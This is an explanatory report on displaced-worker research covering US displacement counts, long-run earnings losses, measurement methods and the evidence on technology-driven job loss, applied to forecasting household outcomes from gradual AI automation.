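# What displaced-worker research predicts about household outcomes from gradual AI automation

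## Who counts as a displaced worker, and how can past layoffs inform forecasts about AI?

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the plant closes or moves, there is too little work, or the employer abolishes the position. Economists have studied it closely since the early 1980s, when many long-serving American workers lost their jobs in a deep recession. They have followed some of those workers' pay for twenty years, and other studies have looked at families' spending, health and children. Economists who model job losses from artificial intelligence (AI) now use this research because it records what people lose when an employer no longer needs their work.

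Researchers can use past layoffs to estimate what workers lose when their jobs disappear, but not to predict how many jobs AI will eliminate or how quickly.

### Who is in the count and who is not

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) gives the official US definition of displaced workers as wage and salary workers aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work for them, or their position or shift was eliminated. Someone who leaves before the closing date still counts. Displaced workers who had been with the employer for at least three years are called long-tenured.

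The minimum tenure is one year in some studies and six in others. Losses tend to rise with tenure, and a long job is also some evidence that the employer was content with the worker. Even a high minimum leaves a sizeable group, since 30% of US workers aged 25 and over had been with their employer for ten years or more in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *30 percent of workers age 25 and over had been with employer*.

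Workers who quit for a better offer or are fired for poor work do not count as displaced, and both groups are large. For an earlier period, the Congressional Research Service's *Long-Tenured Displaced Workers* compares long-tenured displacement with 57.8 million layoffs and discharges of all kinds, including firings for cause, and 113.2 million voluntary departures.

In practice, quitting and displacement can be hard to tell apart. Farber (2015), in *Job Loss in the Great Recession and its Aftermath*, points out that a firm can shrink without laying anyone off if it cuts pay or fails to raise it and the workers with better alternatives leave. Those workers would probably tell an interviewer that they quit. The official count also omits the self-employed, such as a freelance translator whose clients switch to AI. It omits graduates who apply for posts that firms have stopped filling, because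 they had no job to lose, although reduced hiring may be one of the main ways in which AI reduces work.

### The US picture in January 2026

The latest count found that 7.4 million US workers were displaced from January 2023 to December 2025, up from 6.3 million in 2021–23. Of the 7.4 million, 3.3 million were long-tenured.

By January 2026, 66.1% of the long-tenured group had work again, almost the same share as in the January 2024 survey (65.7%). Another 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force. Workers aged 25 to 54 were more likely to have jobs (72.9%) than those aged 55 to 64 (57.3%).

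Pay looks worse than employment. About 49% of the people who had lost a full-time job and found another were earning at least as much as before, compared with about 62% in the previous survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* lists about 1.34 million people who were back in full-time wage and salary work and had reported their old pay. Of these, 656,000 earned as much or more, and 369,000 earned at least 20% less. The 49% figure overstates how well all 3.3 million displaced workers fared, because it leaves out everyone still without a job, 197,000 people who had lost full-time work and now worked part time, and 152,000 who had become self-employed or unpaid family workers.

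These data don't identify AI as a cause of job loss. Interviewers offer a short list of reasons that includes neither AI nor technology. A customer-service agent whose team was replaced by a chatbot might answer "position or shift abolished", the reason for 44.4% of long-tenured displacements, but so might someone who lost a job in a restructuring or merger. Workers whose firm lost customers to an AI competitor might instead answer "insufficient work" or "plant or company closed". Among workers displaced from professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and software, an unusually high 31.0% were still unemployed. AI is one possible explanation, but several others fit equally well.

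### Surveys and pay records

These figures come from the Displaced Worker Supplement, extra questions that the government adds to its monthly household survey every two years. Interviewers ask about job losses in the previous three calendar years, along with the reason, the occupation, old and new pay, and unemployment benefits, a combination that no payroll file holds. Farber considers the supplement well suited to short-run questions, such as whether people found work and what their new jobs paid per week.

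The survey relies on people's memory of past job losses, which is imperfect. People report more job losses from the most recent year than from the two years before it, and they may more easily forget a loss that ended well. The survey also has no built-in comparison group. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, add that its pay comparisons leave out earnings lost while people were out of work, and that respondents misreport wages. They give these as the reasons the survey tends to show smaller losses than pay records do.

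Employers submit pay records for social security or unemployment insurance. Researchers can use these records to follow the same worker for decades, across employers, without relying on anyone's memory. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) became the model for later studies. It used quarterly records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986 to compare 9,568 workers who left their employers with 14,028 who stayed.

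The files don't record why workers left, so Jacobson and colleagues could not tell a layoff from a quit or a firing. Instead, they separated out workers who left firms whose employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. They argued that when a firm shrinks that much, most of the workers who leave do so involuntarily. Versions of this mass-layoff rule have been standard since.

Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin tested the rule in *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements* by linking US pay records to a survey that asked people every four months why a job had ended. Only 55% of those who left during a mass layoff blamed the employer's distress, while the rest gave other reasons, including a better job. However, quits also become more common when a firm contracts, presumably because people see the layoff coming. After subtracting the departures that would have happened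 at a stable firm, Flaaen and colleagues attributed about 85% of the separations to the contraction. The resulting estimates of earnings losses were close to those from pay records alone.

Coverage is a bigger concern. The standard rule misses over 70% of the separations that workers attribute to employer distress, because they happened outside a mass layoff.

People with no recorded pay are also hard to classify, because they may be unemployed, retired, self-employed or living in another state. About 20% of the long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left their firms never had recorded pay in the state again. Jacobson and colleagues required some pay in every calendar year, which excludes both early retirees and people who never found work. When Flaaen and colleagues added back people who were still looking for a job, the persistent loss roughly doubled.

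Survey data and pay records disagree less about displaced workers' losses than they first appear to. In *Estimating the "True" Cost of Job Loss*, von Wachter, Handwerker and Hildreth matched the Displaced Worker Supplement to California pay records for the 1990s. When they used similar methods and corrected for misreported wages, both sources gave similar losses, which were significantly larger than the survey alone suggests.

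### How researchers measure the loss

The earnings loss is the gap between what displaced workers earn and what they would have earned had they kept their jobs. Nobody can observe the second amount, so researchers estimate it from a comparison group of similar workers who kept their jobs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Time | Displaced workers' yearly pay | Comparison group's yearly pay | Difference | Share of starting pay |
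|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years before the loss | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Year before the loss | $50,000 | $52,000 | −$2,000 | −4% |
| Year of the loss (year 1) | $34,000 | $53,000 | −$19,000 | −38% |
| Year 3 | $45,000 | $55,000 | −$10,000 | −20% |
| Year 6 | $50,000 | $58,000 | −$8,000 | −16% |

In year 6, these workers are back at their old pay, so they would be counted in a survey as fully recovered. But they earn $8,000 a year less than people who started at the same pay. The 49% in the January 2026 survey therefore can't be treated as the share of workers who lost nothing.

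The second row also matters because pay in Pennsylvania began to fall about three years before workers left, as temporary layoffs became more common. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that their estimate of the loss would have been nearly 50% smaller with only one year of pay data from before workers left.

Real studies have groups that do not start level, so they use a regression. In simplified form, the one in Davis and von Wachter is:

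eᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βXᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

Here e is the pay of worker i in year t. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between people, γₜ accounts for changes in everyone's pay that year, and X is age. Dᵏ equals 1 when the worker is in the kth year relative to displacement, and is always 0 for the comparison group. Each δₖ is the loss in year k, from six years before displacement to twenty years after it, and u is chance variation.

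To express twenty years of losses as one number, researchers calculate the present value, which shrinks later losses by a yearly discount rate. Davis and von Wachter use 5%, counting from the year of displacement. The $8,000 loss in year 6 then counts as $8,000 ÷ 1.05⁵, or about $6,270. A loss of $8,000 in each of twenty years totals $160,000 undiscounted and about $105,000 in present value, roughly two years of the original pay. This is realistic because their average losses for US men range from 1.4 to 2.8 years of earlier pay, depending on the unemployment rate when the men lost their jobs.

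Estimated losses depend heavily on who displaced workers are compared with. Davis and von Wachter use only workers who stayed with their employer in the displacement year and the next two, and Jacobson and colleagues use only those who stayed until their data ended. Both therefore measure losses against unusually secure jobs, which may raise the estimates, although Davis and von Wachter report that their results hold under other stability requirements.

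Studies can also understate losses if the workers who survive a mass layoff suffer too, and this error is more worrying for AI. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with those who had stayed at the same shrinking firm, the estimated loss five years later was $1,200 a quarter instead of $1,500, because the stayers' earnings had fallen behind too. If AI holds down pay across a whole occupation, comparing displaced workers with people still in that occupation will miss that part of the loss.

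### What gradual automation means

In gradual automation, AI takes over work tasks in steps over years, so job losses are spread across time and occupations. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) describes this with a small model in which a fixed share of all work, ī, is eventually automated. The fraction of that share already adopted, a, grows at the rate κa(1 − a), so adoption follows an S-shaped curve and is fastest at the halfway point. The yearly flow of displaced workers is īκa(1 − a), which peaks at īκ/4. The total still to come is ī(1 − a₀), where a₀ is the fraction adopted at the start. This total doesn't depend on the adoption speed κ, so faster adoption changes when people lose their jobs but not how many lose them.

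Levy Yeyati compares a slow path, where adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its eventual level, with a fast path, where it takes 4.4 years. On the slow path, displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year. The same formula gives a peak of nearly 9% on the fast path.

Assuming a fixed total helps isolate the effect of speed. But an employer with fifteen years to adjust can cut some jobs without displacing anyone, by leaving posts empty as people retire.

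Slow automation would also be hard to detect with the standard tools. Davis and von Wachter look for a fall in employment of at least 30% within two years, so a firm that sheds 5% of its staff every year would never qualify. Under the longer window that Jacobson and colleagues used, it would qualify in about the seventh year. Most of what economists know about displacement comes from sudden, large cuts, and staged AI adoption may produce few of those.

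### From a lost job to a household's spending

To predict how automation will affect a family's budget, we need to estimate how many people lose work, how much each of them loses, how much of that loss public support and the household absorb, and how much remains as lower spending or other harm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a model of how firms decide how many workers to replace, combines most of these steps in one expression. Each displaced worker who earned wage w reduces spendable income by (1 − η)w, where η is the share of the wage that new jobs, transfers and other sources replace.

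To forecast household outcomes, we have to split η again, because a new job, a benefit cheque and a partner's overtime support a household in different ways. Suppose the worker in the invented table loses $19,000 in the first year. Unemployment benefits bring in $7,000, a replacement rate of 37%. The partner earns an extra $2,000, and the couple draw $4,000 from savings and cut their spending by the remaining $6,000. They then have $4,000 less to draw on if the second year is no better.

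Each step in the forecast relies on studies of different people, so multiplying their results carelessly gives absurd totals. For example, the losses Davis and von Wachter estimate should not be applied to all 7.4 million workers in the latest US count. Their main sample is men aged 50 or under with at least three years' tenure at firms with 50 or more employees, about a third of male workers of that age in the industries they cover. They note that many job losses, perhaps most, involve little financial hardship. In Pennsylvania, the earnings of long-serving workers who left firms that were not carrying out mass layoffs caught up within three to five years.

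## How much do displaced workers lose, and why do the losses last?

Five or six years after a mass layoff, long-serving US workers earn roughly 15 to 25% less than similar workers who kept their jobs. They lose earnings at first mainly because they are out of work, and later mainly because they earn less per hour. These averages apply only to mass layoffs, and economists still disagree about how much of the long-run gap the original layoff caused.

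### Three estimates from US pay records

Jacobson and colleagues followed Pennsylvania workers, mostly in their thirties and forties, who had spent at least six years with one employer and left between 1980 and 1986. Just before a mass layoff, the workers about to lose their jobs were already earning about $1,000 a quarter less than expected. Six years later they were earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their earlier pay, and the gap had barely narrowed since the third year. Employers might have picked people whose pay was growing slowly anyway, so Jacobson and colleagues also let each worker's pay follow its own growth rate, which made the estimated loss larger.

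Workers outside the steel industry also had lasting losses. Five years after losing their jobs, workers from primary metals plants were earning $11,200 a year less than expected, and workers from outside manufacturing were earning $4,800 a year less. The smallest loss the study reports for any industry group was $2,530 a year, in finance and services.

Davis and von Wachter used nationwide Social Security records to study men who lost their jobs between 1980 and 2005. Men displaced in a recession earned 39% less than expected in the first year and 15 to 20% less between ten and twenty years later. Men displaced in an expansion earned 25% less than expected in the first year and about 10% less in the second decade.

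The present-value figures of 1.4 and 2.8 years of pay come from adding up yearly losses like these. The records end in 2008, so nobody displaced after 1988 has a full twenty years of data. Davis and von Wachter therefore use estimated losses for the first ten years and assume that the loss in year 10 then fades at a common yearly rate, λ:

PV = Σₛ₌₁¹⁰ δₛ ÷ 1.05ˢ⁻¹ + Σₛ₌₁₁²⁰ δ₁₀(1 − λ)ˢ⁻¹⁰ ÷ 1.05ˢ⁻¹

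Here δₛ is the loss in year s. The example below is a man who earned $50,000 and lost his job in a recession. The 39% and 15% are from the study, and the 20% is a round number for the years between.

| Year after job loss | Loss per year | Simple total | Present value at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19,500 (39%) | $19,500 | $19,500 |
| 2 to 10 | $10,000 (20%) | $90,000 | $71,100 |
| 11 to 20 | $7,500 (15%) | $75,000 | $37,300 |
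| All 20 years | | $184,500 | $127,900 |

His total loss is about 2.6 years of his old pay, close to the 2.5 years that Davis and von Wachter report for recessions. Nearly 30% of the loss comes after year ten, where the published figures rely on the assumption that losses fade.

Across all the years studied, the men lost an average of 1.7 years of their earlier pay, or 12% of what they would otherwise have earned over the two decades. The loss was about 1.1 years of pay when unemployment was below 5%, 1.6 years when it was 5 to 7%, 2.1 years when it was 7 to 8%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. Earnings seem to drop further at first in a weak labour market, then recover at about the same pace as in good times.

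The unemployment rate accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in workers' losses between years. In Pennsylvania, workers displaced around Pittsburgh lost $700 more a quarter in the long run than those around Philadelphia, where unemployment was much lower. Even so, Jacobson and colleagues estimated that a statewide labour market as strong as Philadelphia's would have cut the average long-term loss by only 30%.

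Neither study could tell whether people were working fewer hours or earning less per hour. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, could, because employers in Washington State must report hours as well as pay. They followed 2,690 workers with at least six years' tenure who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010, and compared them with 13,290 who stayed with the same employer until the end of 2014. In the quarter after the job loss, the displaced workers earned 49% less than expected. Five years later they earned about 16% less. (This and the other long-run Washington percentages are differences in logarithms, so ordinary percentages would be slightly smaller.)

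Everyone in that sample had claimed unemployment benefits at some point. The comparison group therefore consisted of people who had been through a temporary layoff, which probably makes the estimate too low. When Lachowska and colleagues included people who had never claimed benefits, the sample grew to 6,170 displaced workers and the five-year loss rose to 23%.

| | Jacobson and colleagues | Davis and von Wachter | Lachowska and colleagues |
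|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Pennsylvania | United States | Washington State |
| Years of job loss | 1980–86 | 1980–2005 | 2008–10 |
| Minimum tenure | 6 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| Comparison group stayed with employer | until 1986 | in the year of the layoff and the next two | until 2014 |
| Later loss | 25% after 6 years | about 10% (expansions) or 15–20% (recessions) after 10–20 years | 16% after 5 years, or 23% in the wider sample |
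| Present value over 20 years | not calculated | 1.7 years of pay on average | 2.5 years of pay, if the loss in year 5 never shrinks |

### Why pay stays low

**Hours and hourly pay.** In the first quarter after the layoff, the Washington workers worked 42% fewer hours than expected, which accounted for about three-quarters of their lost earnings. After five years, the gap had shrunk to about 14 hours a quarter, or roughly one hour a week, and accounted for about 30% of the remaining loss. The other 70% came from lower hourly pay, which fell by about 13% straight away and was still 11.5% lower after five years.

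A worker can therefore return to full-time employment and still have most of the long-term loss. This limits how well forecasts based on re-employment rates can predict household income.

How long someone is out of work predicts how much they lose. In *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) found that US workers who went through little or no joblessness after a mass layoff lost nothing on average, while those with long spells had large and persistent losses. The workers who moved quickly may already have had good offers. If so, getting others into jobs faster would reduce their losses by less than the comparison suggests.

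Displaced workers might earn less because they move to a lower-paying employer. Some employers pay more than others would pay the same people. Economists call the difference an employer premium and estimate it by following workers who change jobs. If people usually gain 10% when they move from firm A to firm B, firm B has the higher premium.

About 70% of the Washington workers moved to an employer with a similar or higher pay premium. Roughly half moved to an employer in the same fifth of the pay ranking as their old one. Two years later, their hourly pay was still down 7%, compared with 1% for ordinary job changers who made the same kind of move. For the 30% who moved to a lower-paying employer, hourly pay fell 29%, and the loss of premium explained almost two-thirds of that drop.

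Lachowska and colleagues split the average cut in hourly pay after five years as follows:

11.5 = 2.0 (employer premium) + 6.5 (match) + 3.0 (everything else)

The premium's share is therefore 17%. *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses* (Moore and Scott-Clayton, 2025) finds that lost premiums explain a quarter of a 22% long-run earnings loss in Ohio, but half of the loss for people laid off by manufacturers. In some German research, they explain nearly all of the loss. Lachowska and colleagues still found a small role for premiums when they applied the German sample rules and methods to their own data, so the two labour markets probably do differ.

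The largest part of the Washington wage loss, 57%, comes from losing the match, economists' term for the extra pay that a particular worker earns with a particular employer. A machinist might know one factory's unreliable equipment better than anyone else, so she earns more there than her general skill and the factory's usual pay would predict. She can't take that extra pay to another employer.

Lachowska and colleagues suggest that long-serving workers kept their jobs so long because they were unusually well matched to them, so a typical new job will be a worse match even if nothing is wrong with it. They also found no sign that the workers were finding better matches over time. The part of the wage loss due to the match grew from about 2 percentage points just after the layoff to 6.5 five years later.

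Nobody observes the fit between a worker and an employer directly, so the researchers estimate it from pay. They take a worker's average pay in a job, subtract what is typical of that worker and of that employer, and adjust for years of service. The remainder could include a favourable pay agreement or an occupational skill that the new employer has no use for, as well as real productivity.

The remaining 26% comes from starting over with a new employer. It includes lost seniority, raises the old employer had promised for later, and any stigma from the layoff. This part accounted for about 9.5 percentage points of the wage loss in the first quarter and 3 after five years. It was the only one of the three parts that shrank as people built up time in the new job.

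**Skills that don't transfer.** Carrington and Fallick (2017), in *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?*, point out that there are credible explanations for lasting losses besides lost skill, which policy debates often treat as *the* reason. The Pennsylvania results partially support the skill explanation. Six years after the layoff, manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job were earning 18 to 20% less than expected, while those who left manufacturing were earning 38% less. But among those who stayed in manufacturing, returning to the same narrow industry made no real difference. Those workers still lost 20%, even though their skills should have been most useful there.

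Davis and von Wachter cite several studies in which losses rise with the time a worker has spent in an industry or occupation, so some skills seem to be specific to that industry or occupation. But workers who change occupation don't always fare badly. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) studied 15,500 workers whose firms closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. Those who lost least tended to change industry, occupation or region soon after the closure. Those who lost most moved less at first but then had to change repeatedly, and eventually made about as many switches.

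Displaced workers have less stable jobs and more erratic earnings for up to ten years, according to Davis and von Wachter. One reason is that they start their new jobs without seniority. Men with three to five years' tenure are considerably more likely to lose their jobs in a mass layoff than men with six or more, so a worker who loses fifteen years of seniority also loses some protection against another layoff. There is no indication that displaced workers accept lower pay in return for steadier jobs.

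Standard economic models tend to predict smaller losses than these. Davis and von Wachter tested a group of widely used models in which unemployed people search for work and employers search for staff. In the most successful one, workers restart in a poorly paid job and climb to better ones, but the predicted losses were still less than a quarter as large as the real ones. Having to restart in a worse job and work back up evidently explains only a small part of the loss.

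### Do the estimates overstate the loss?

Comparing displaced workers with people who never lose a job biases the result. Pawel Krolikowski demonstrates this with a simulated economy in the Cleveland Fed's *Measuring the True Impact of Job Loss on Future Earnings* (2017). Every worker earns 10 per period. In each period, 15% lose their jobs, go unpaid for one period, and return at the same wage, so a job loss costs 10 at the time and nothing later. The standard method still finds a permanent loss of 1.5 per period, because displaced workers continue to face the 15% risk after their first job loss, while the comparison group includes only people who never lose a job.

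He then applied both methods to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US household survey. Earnings dropped by about 30% and barely recovered in ten years when he compared displaced workers with people who had never lost a job. When he compared them with people who kept their jobs in the year of the displacement, the initial drop was about the same, but after eight years the loss was no longer distinguishable from zero. In *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (2017), the estimated long-run loss falls from 25% to as low as 5%.

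I would not read the 5% as the true cost to a household, and Krolikowski says his method gives a lower bound in more realistic simulations.

 

His method treats each later job loss as a separate event, so it can understate the harm from the first. If the first layoff pushes someone into insecure work and they lose two more jobs as a result, the estimate leaves out the damage from those later losses, even though the family still bears it. The older method overstates the loss because it ignores that people who keep their jobs this year still have a 3 to 4% chance of losing them in each later year. A household's actual loss is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

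In the Washington data, the estimated five-year earnings loss fell from 16% to 8% when Lachowska and colleagues included workers who left their employers after 2010 in the comparison group. With that change, hours recovered completely, but the loss in hourly pay only shrank from 11.5% to 8%, so lower hourly pay is the better-established part of the lasting loss. Davis and von Wachter also include later leavers in their comparison group, and still find losses of 10 to 20% in the second decade.

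Employers might also lay off people whose pay would have stagnated anyway. To check, Davis and von Wachter's collaborators compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms. An employer's choice of whom to dismiss can't affect this comparison, which produced very similar results.

### Who is missing from the averages

Excluding people who disappear from the records tends to shrink the estimated losses, whereas the choice of comparison group tends to inflate them. Like Jacobson and colleagues, Lachowska and colleagues included only workers with some pay in every calendar year, which removed 1,509 of their 4,199 displaced workers, or 36%.

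Putting those workers back raised the five-year earnings loss from 16% to 25%, even though the calculation still ignores quarters with no pay. The enlarged group was also 18% less likely than the comparison group to have any recorded pay in a given quarter, compared with 3% before those workers were added. Only 26 of the 1,509 never reappeared in the records. Some of the others were presumably unemployed for long periods, but the records don't show how many.

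The focus on men is a fairly small limitation, because displaced women also lose a lot. Women displaced between the ages of 21 and 50 lost earnings with a present value of 1.5 years of their earlier pay, compared with 1.7 years for men. Women displaced in recessions lost more than men did (3.3 years compared with 2.5).

Workers with only a few years' tenure can lose almost as much as longer-serving workers, though sometimes for a different reason. Davis and von Wachter find a present-value loss of 2.0 years of pay for men with at least six years' tenure, and slightly smaller losses for men with three to five. In Washington, workers with three or four years' tenure had lost 15% after five years, compared with 16% for the long-serving group. Unlike the long-serving group's loss, nearly all of theirs came from working fewer hours, and their hourly pay was only about 1% lower. Lachowska and colleagues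 suspect that these workers could not get the hours they wanted.

Low-paid workers also have lasting losses. *How Replaceable Is a Low-Wage Job?* reports that US full-time workers on $15 an hour or less earned 13% less six years after losing a job when their firm contracted, for a total loss of more than $40,000. Most of the loss came from lower employment and shorter hours. Workers on $15 to $30 an hour lost a comparable share, mainly through lower hourly pay. Workers with short tenure or low pay can lose a lot of income even though they have little seniority and their old job was not an especially good match.

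The size of the layoff may matter more than any of these characteristics. Swedish employers must generally dismiss the newest staff first, and *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) used the resulting cut-offs to compare workers who narrowly lost their jobs with workers who narrowly kept them. It found permanent losses only after mass layoffs, and full recovery after smaller ones. The Pennsylvania workers who left firms without mass layoffs also recovered, but some of them had quit by choice, so the Swedish study is a stronger test.

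Cederlöf's result is reassuring about gradual automation if AI removes a few jobs at a time. It would be less reassuring if many employers cut the same kind of job in the same year, because the displaced workers would then compete for the same vacancies, much as they do after a mass layoff.

### How much individual losses vary

Losses also vary widely around the average, even among workers displaced by the same event. Hanushek and colleagues compared each displaced German worker with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of similar people at other firms whose earlier pay had followed the same path. For the 30 workers in the sample from a heating and ventilation company that closed, the average loss peaked at about €18,000 in the third year, or 38% of earlier pay. Roughly a third had immediate, sharp losses, while many others earned about as much as their synthetic controls, or more.

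Across all 15,500 workers, the average loss over five years was 1.26 years of earlier pay, but the most common loss was 0.28 years, or about three months of pay. Nearly a fifth of the workers gained. Hanushek and colleagues conclude that most displaced workers recover quickly and that a small number of catastrophic losses drive the average.

When the German workers are divided into ten equal groups by size of loss, the six worst-hit groups never return, on average, to the path their earnings were on before the closure. The data count people who became self-employed or joined the civil service as earning nothing, which probably exaggerates some of the largest losses. In the US records, Davis and von Wachter report that the median worker's loss is about as large as the average and lasts longer.

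The finding that individual losses are hard to predict looks more secure. Age, education, sex, occupation, location and the closing firm together explained only 17% of the variation in the German losses. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, which uses Swedish data, also finds as much variation within groups of similar age and schooling as between them. Industry and the local labour market do, however, explain a good part of the differences between workplaces. A forecast for one household should therefore give a wide range, from almost no lasting loss to several years of lost pay, even when we know the worker's age, occupation and employer.

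## Is losing a job to new technology worse than losing it for another reason?

Losing a job to new technology is probably worse, at least in the United States. People displaced from occupations that technology is shrinking take about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their real pay grows about 5 percentage points less over the next ten years. But many people in a shrinking occupation leave by choice or stay until they retire. Swedish workers who started out in such occupations lost only 2 to 5% of their career earnings on average.

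### Why technology could make a job loss worse

A machinist whose factory closes because of bad management can look for the same work at another factory. If a new machine has made the machinist's skill less valuable everywhere, the machinist loses that value as well as the seniority and good match that any long-serving worker can lose. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, note that nineteenth-century artisan shoemakers suffered permanent losses of lifetime earnings when machines took over their craft.

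Technology can cut the number of jobs in an occupation, as it did for typists, or change the skills employers ask for without changing the number of jobs. Architects still find work, but job advertisements for them ask for software skills far more often than in 2007. We would expect workers displaced from a shrinking occupation to search longer. Where requirements have risen, displaced workers might find work just as quickly, but in a lower-paid occupation that still uses their skills.

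*Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) uses a model with two occupations to show how rising skill requirements hurt displaced workers. One occupation uses more advanced technology, pays more, and hires only people above a minimum level of skill. Everyone else works in the simpler occupation. When a better technology arrives in the advanced occupation, new jobs there pay more but require more skill. People who already work there can keep their jobs and continue using the old technology. A worker whose skill falls between the old minimum and the new one is therefore unaffected until they are laid off. Then no employer in the advanced occupation will hire them, and they have to take a job in the simpler one.

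Displaced workers who meet the new minimum end up with higher pay than before. The average effect on people displaced from the advanced occupation is therefore:

average change in pay = (1 − π)γ − πη

Here π is the share of displaced workers who no longer qualify, γ is the pay rise for those who do, and η is the pay cut for those who don't, with both pay changes measured as a share of old pay. Displaced workers lose on average if π is greater than γ ÷ (γ + η).

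Suppose the advanced occupation pays $60,000, its new jobs pay $66,000, and the simpler occupation pays $45,000. Then γ is 10% and η is 25%, so displaced workers lose on average if more than 29% of them fail to qualify for the new jobs. If 40% fail, the average loss is 4%, although the workers who qualify gain 10% and the others lose 25%.

### What happened when software requirements rose

Braxton and Taska measured how quickly computer and software requirements were rising in each occupation by calculating how much the share of online job ads asking for those skills grew between 2007 and 2017. They combined this with data from the Displaced Worker Supplement, the US survey that also provides the official displacement count.

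Pay fell further for displaced workers from occupations where requirements had risen quickly. Braxton and Taska's *Online Appendix* (2022) estimates an extra loss of about 3.4% for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of additional exposure to rising requirements. One standard deviation more exposure also made workers 14.6 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paid occupation, as 34% of the whole sample did.

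These workers took about as long as others to find a job. The difference in time without work between occupations one standard deviation above and below the average was only about 0.2 weeks. The extra pay loss was about as large for people who found work within seven weeks as for people who took longer. This suggests that the workers' skills had fallen behind while they were still employed, as the model assumes, rather than during unemployment.

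Braxton (2020), in *Essays on Macroeconomics and Labor Economics*, gives more detail from an earlier version of the research, which measured requirements from 2010 to 2017. Displaced workers earned about 2% less in their new jobs than in their old ones if they came from the fifth of occupations where requirements grew least, and nearly 15% less if they came from the fifth where requirements grew most. In that last group, people who changed occupation earned nearly 19% less, while people who stayed in their occupation earned just over 3% less. Some of this gap may exist because the most capable workers are the ones rehired in their old occupation.

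Braxton and Taska's best-known estimate is that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in US earnings after job loss, compared with about half in the 2020 version. They built a fuller model of the labour market, removed technological change from it, and calculated how much of the loss disappeared, so the estimate depends on how accurate the model is. The survey data on pay also cover only people who had found new jobs, and in the 2020 version their weekly pay was only about 6.5% below its old level two years later. It is therefore doubtful that the 45% applies to the 15 to 25% losses that studies of pay records find after mass layoffs.

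Braxton studies technology that makes workers more productive if they know how to use it, and does not study automation, which replaces them. Occupations with fast-rising software requirements kept about the same share of US employment from 2007 to 2017, and their average pay rose faster than in other occupations. The results are therefore much more relevant to an accountant whose next employer will expect experience with AI tools than to a translator whose clients no longer need translators.

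### Goldman Sachs on shrinking occupations

Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels used the National Longitudinal Surveys, which follow the same Americans for decades, to track more than 20,000 people born in the 1950s and 1960s or in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment the most. They then compared workers displaced from those occupations with other displaced workers and with people who had never been displaced.

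Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*, reports that workers displaced by technology took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers. After they found one, their real earnings loss was more than 3% larger, presumably as a share of earlier pay. They also tended to move into more routine jobs that required less analysis and less dealing with people.

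Over the ten years after the job loss, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew almost 10 percentage points less than those of never-displaced workers and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. This implies that other displaced workers fell about 5 points behind the never-displaced, and that the shortfall was roughly twice as large when technology caused the job loss. For someone who had earned $60,000, each 5 points is worth about $3,000 a year by the end of the decade.

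Comparing workers displaced from shrinking occupations with other displaced workers is more reliable, because it avoids the bias of comparing them with people who never lose a job. However, pay in shrinking occupations may have been growing slowly anyway, and some workers in those occupations must have lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to technology.

Recessions widened the gap between technology-displaced workers and other displaced workers. Time without work rose by roughly another three weeks, and the risks of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force each rose by 5 percentage points. Lichtenberg notes that firms cut a disproportionate number of routine jobs during downturns. If employers adopt AI in the same way, more of the workers it displaces will be looking for work when few firms are hiring.

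The April study also covered housing and marriage. People displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. They were also less likely to be married at any given age than people who had never been displaced. That comparison is evidence about early-career job loss, but it can't show whether losing a job to technology hurts a person's chances of marrying more than losing one for another reason.

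Goldman appears to disagree with Braxton and Taska about whether people who lose jobs to technology stay out of work longer than other displaced workers. The difference probably comes from the occupations they chose. Goldman picked occupations that were losing jobs, so displaced workers had fewer vacancies to apply for. Braxton and Taska's exposed occupations weren't shrinking, and people displaced from them found work just as fast as other displaced workers, but often had to accept lower pay.

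### Early evidence from AI-exposed jobs

Mei's October 2026 study of recent job losses uses data on more than 15,000 people in the Displaced Worker Supplement who were displaced between 2016 and 2025. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their job. Mei describes these effects as similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology.

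The one-year result is less certain than the extra month. The survey took place in January 2026, so among people displaced in 2025, only those who lost their jobs at the very start of the year could have been looking for about a year. The estimate must therefore rest on a small group or on extrapolation. It is also too soon to know how these workers' pay will change over ten years.

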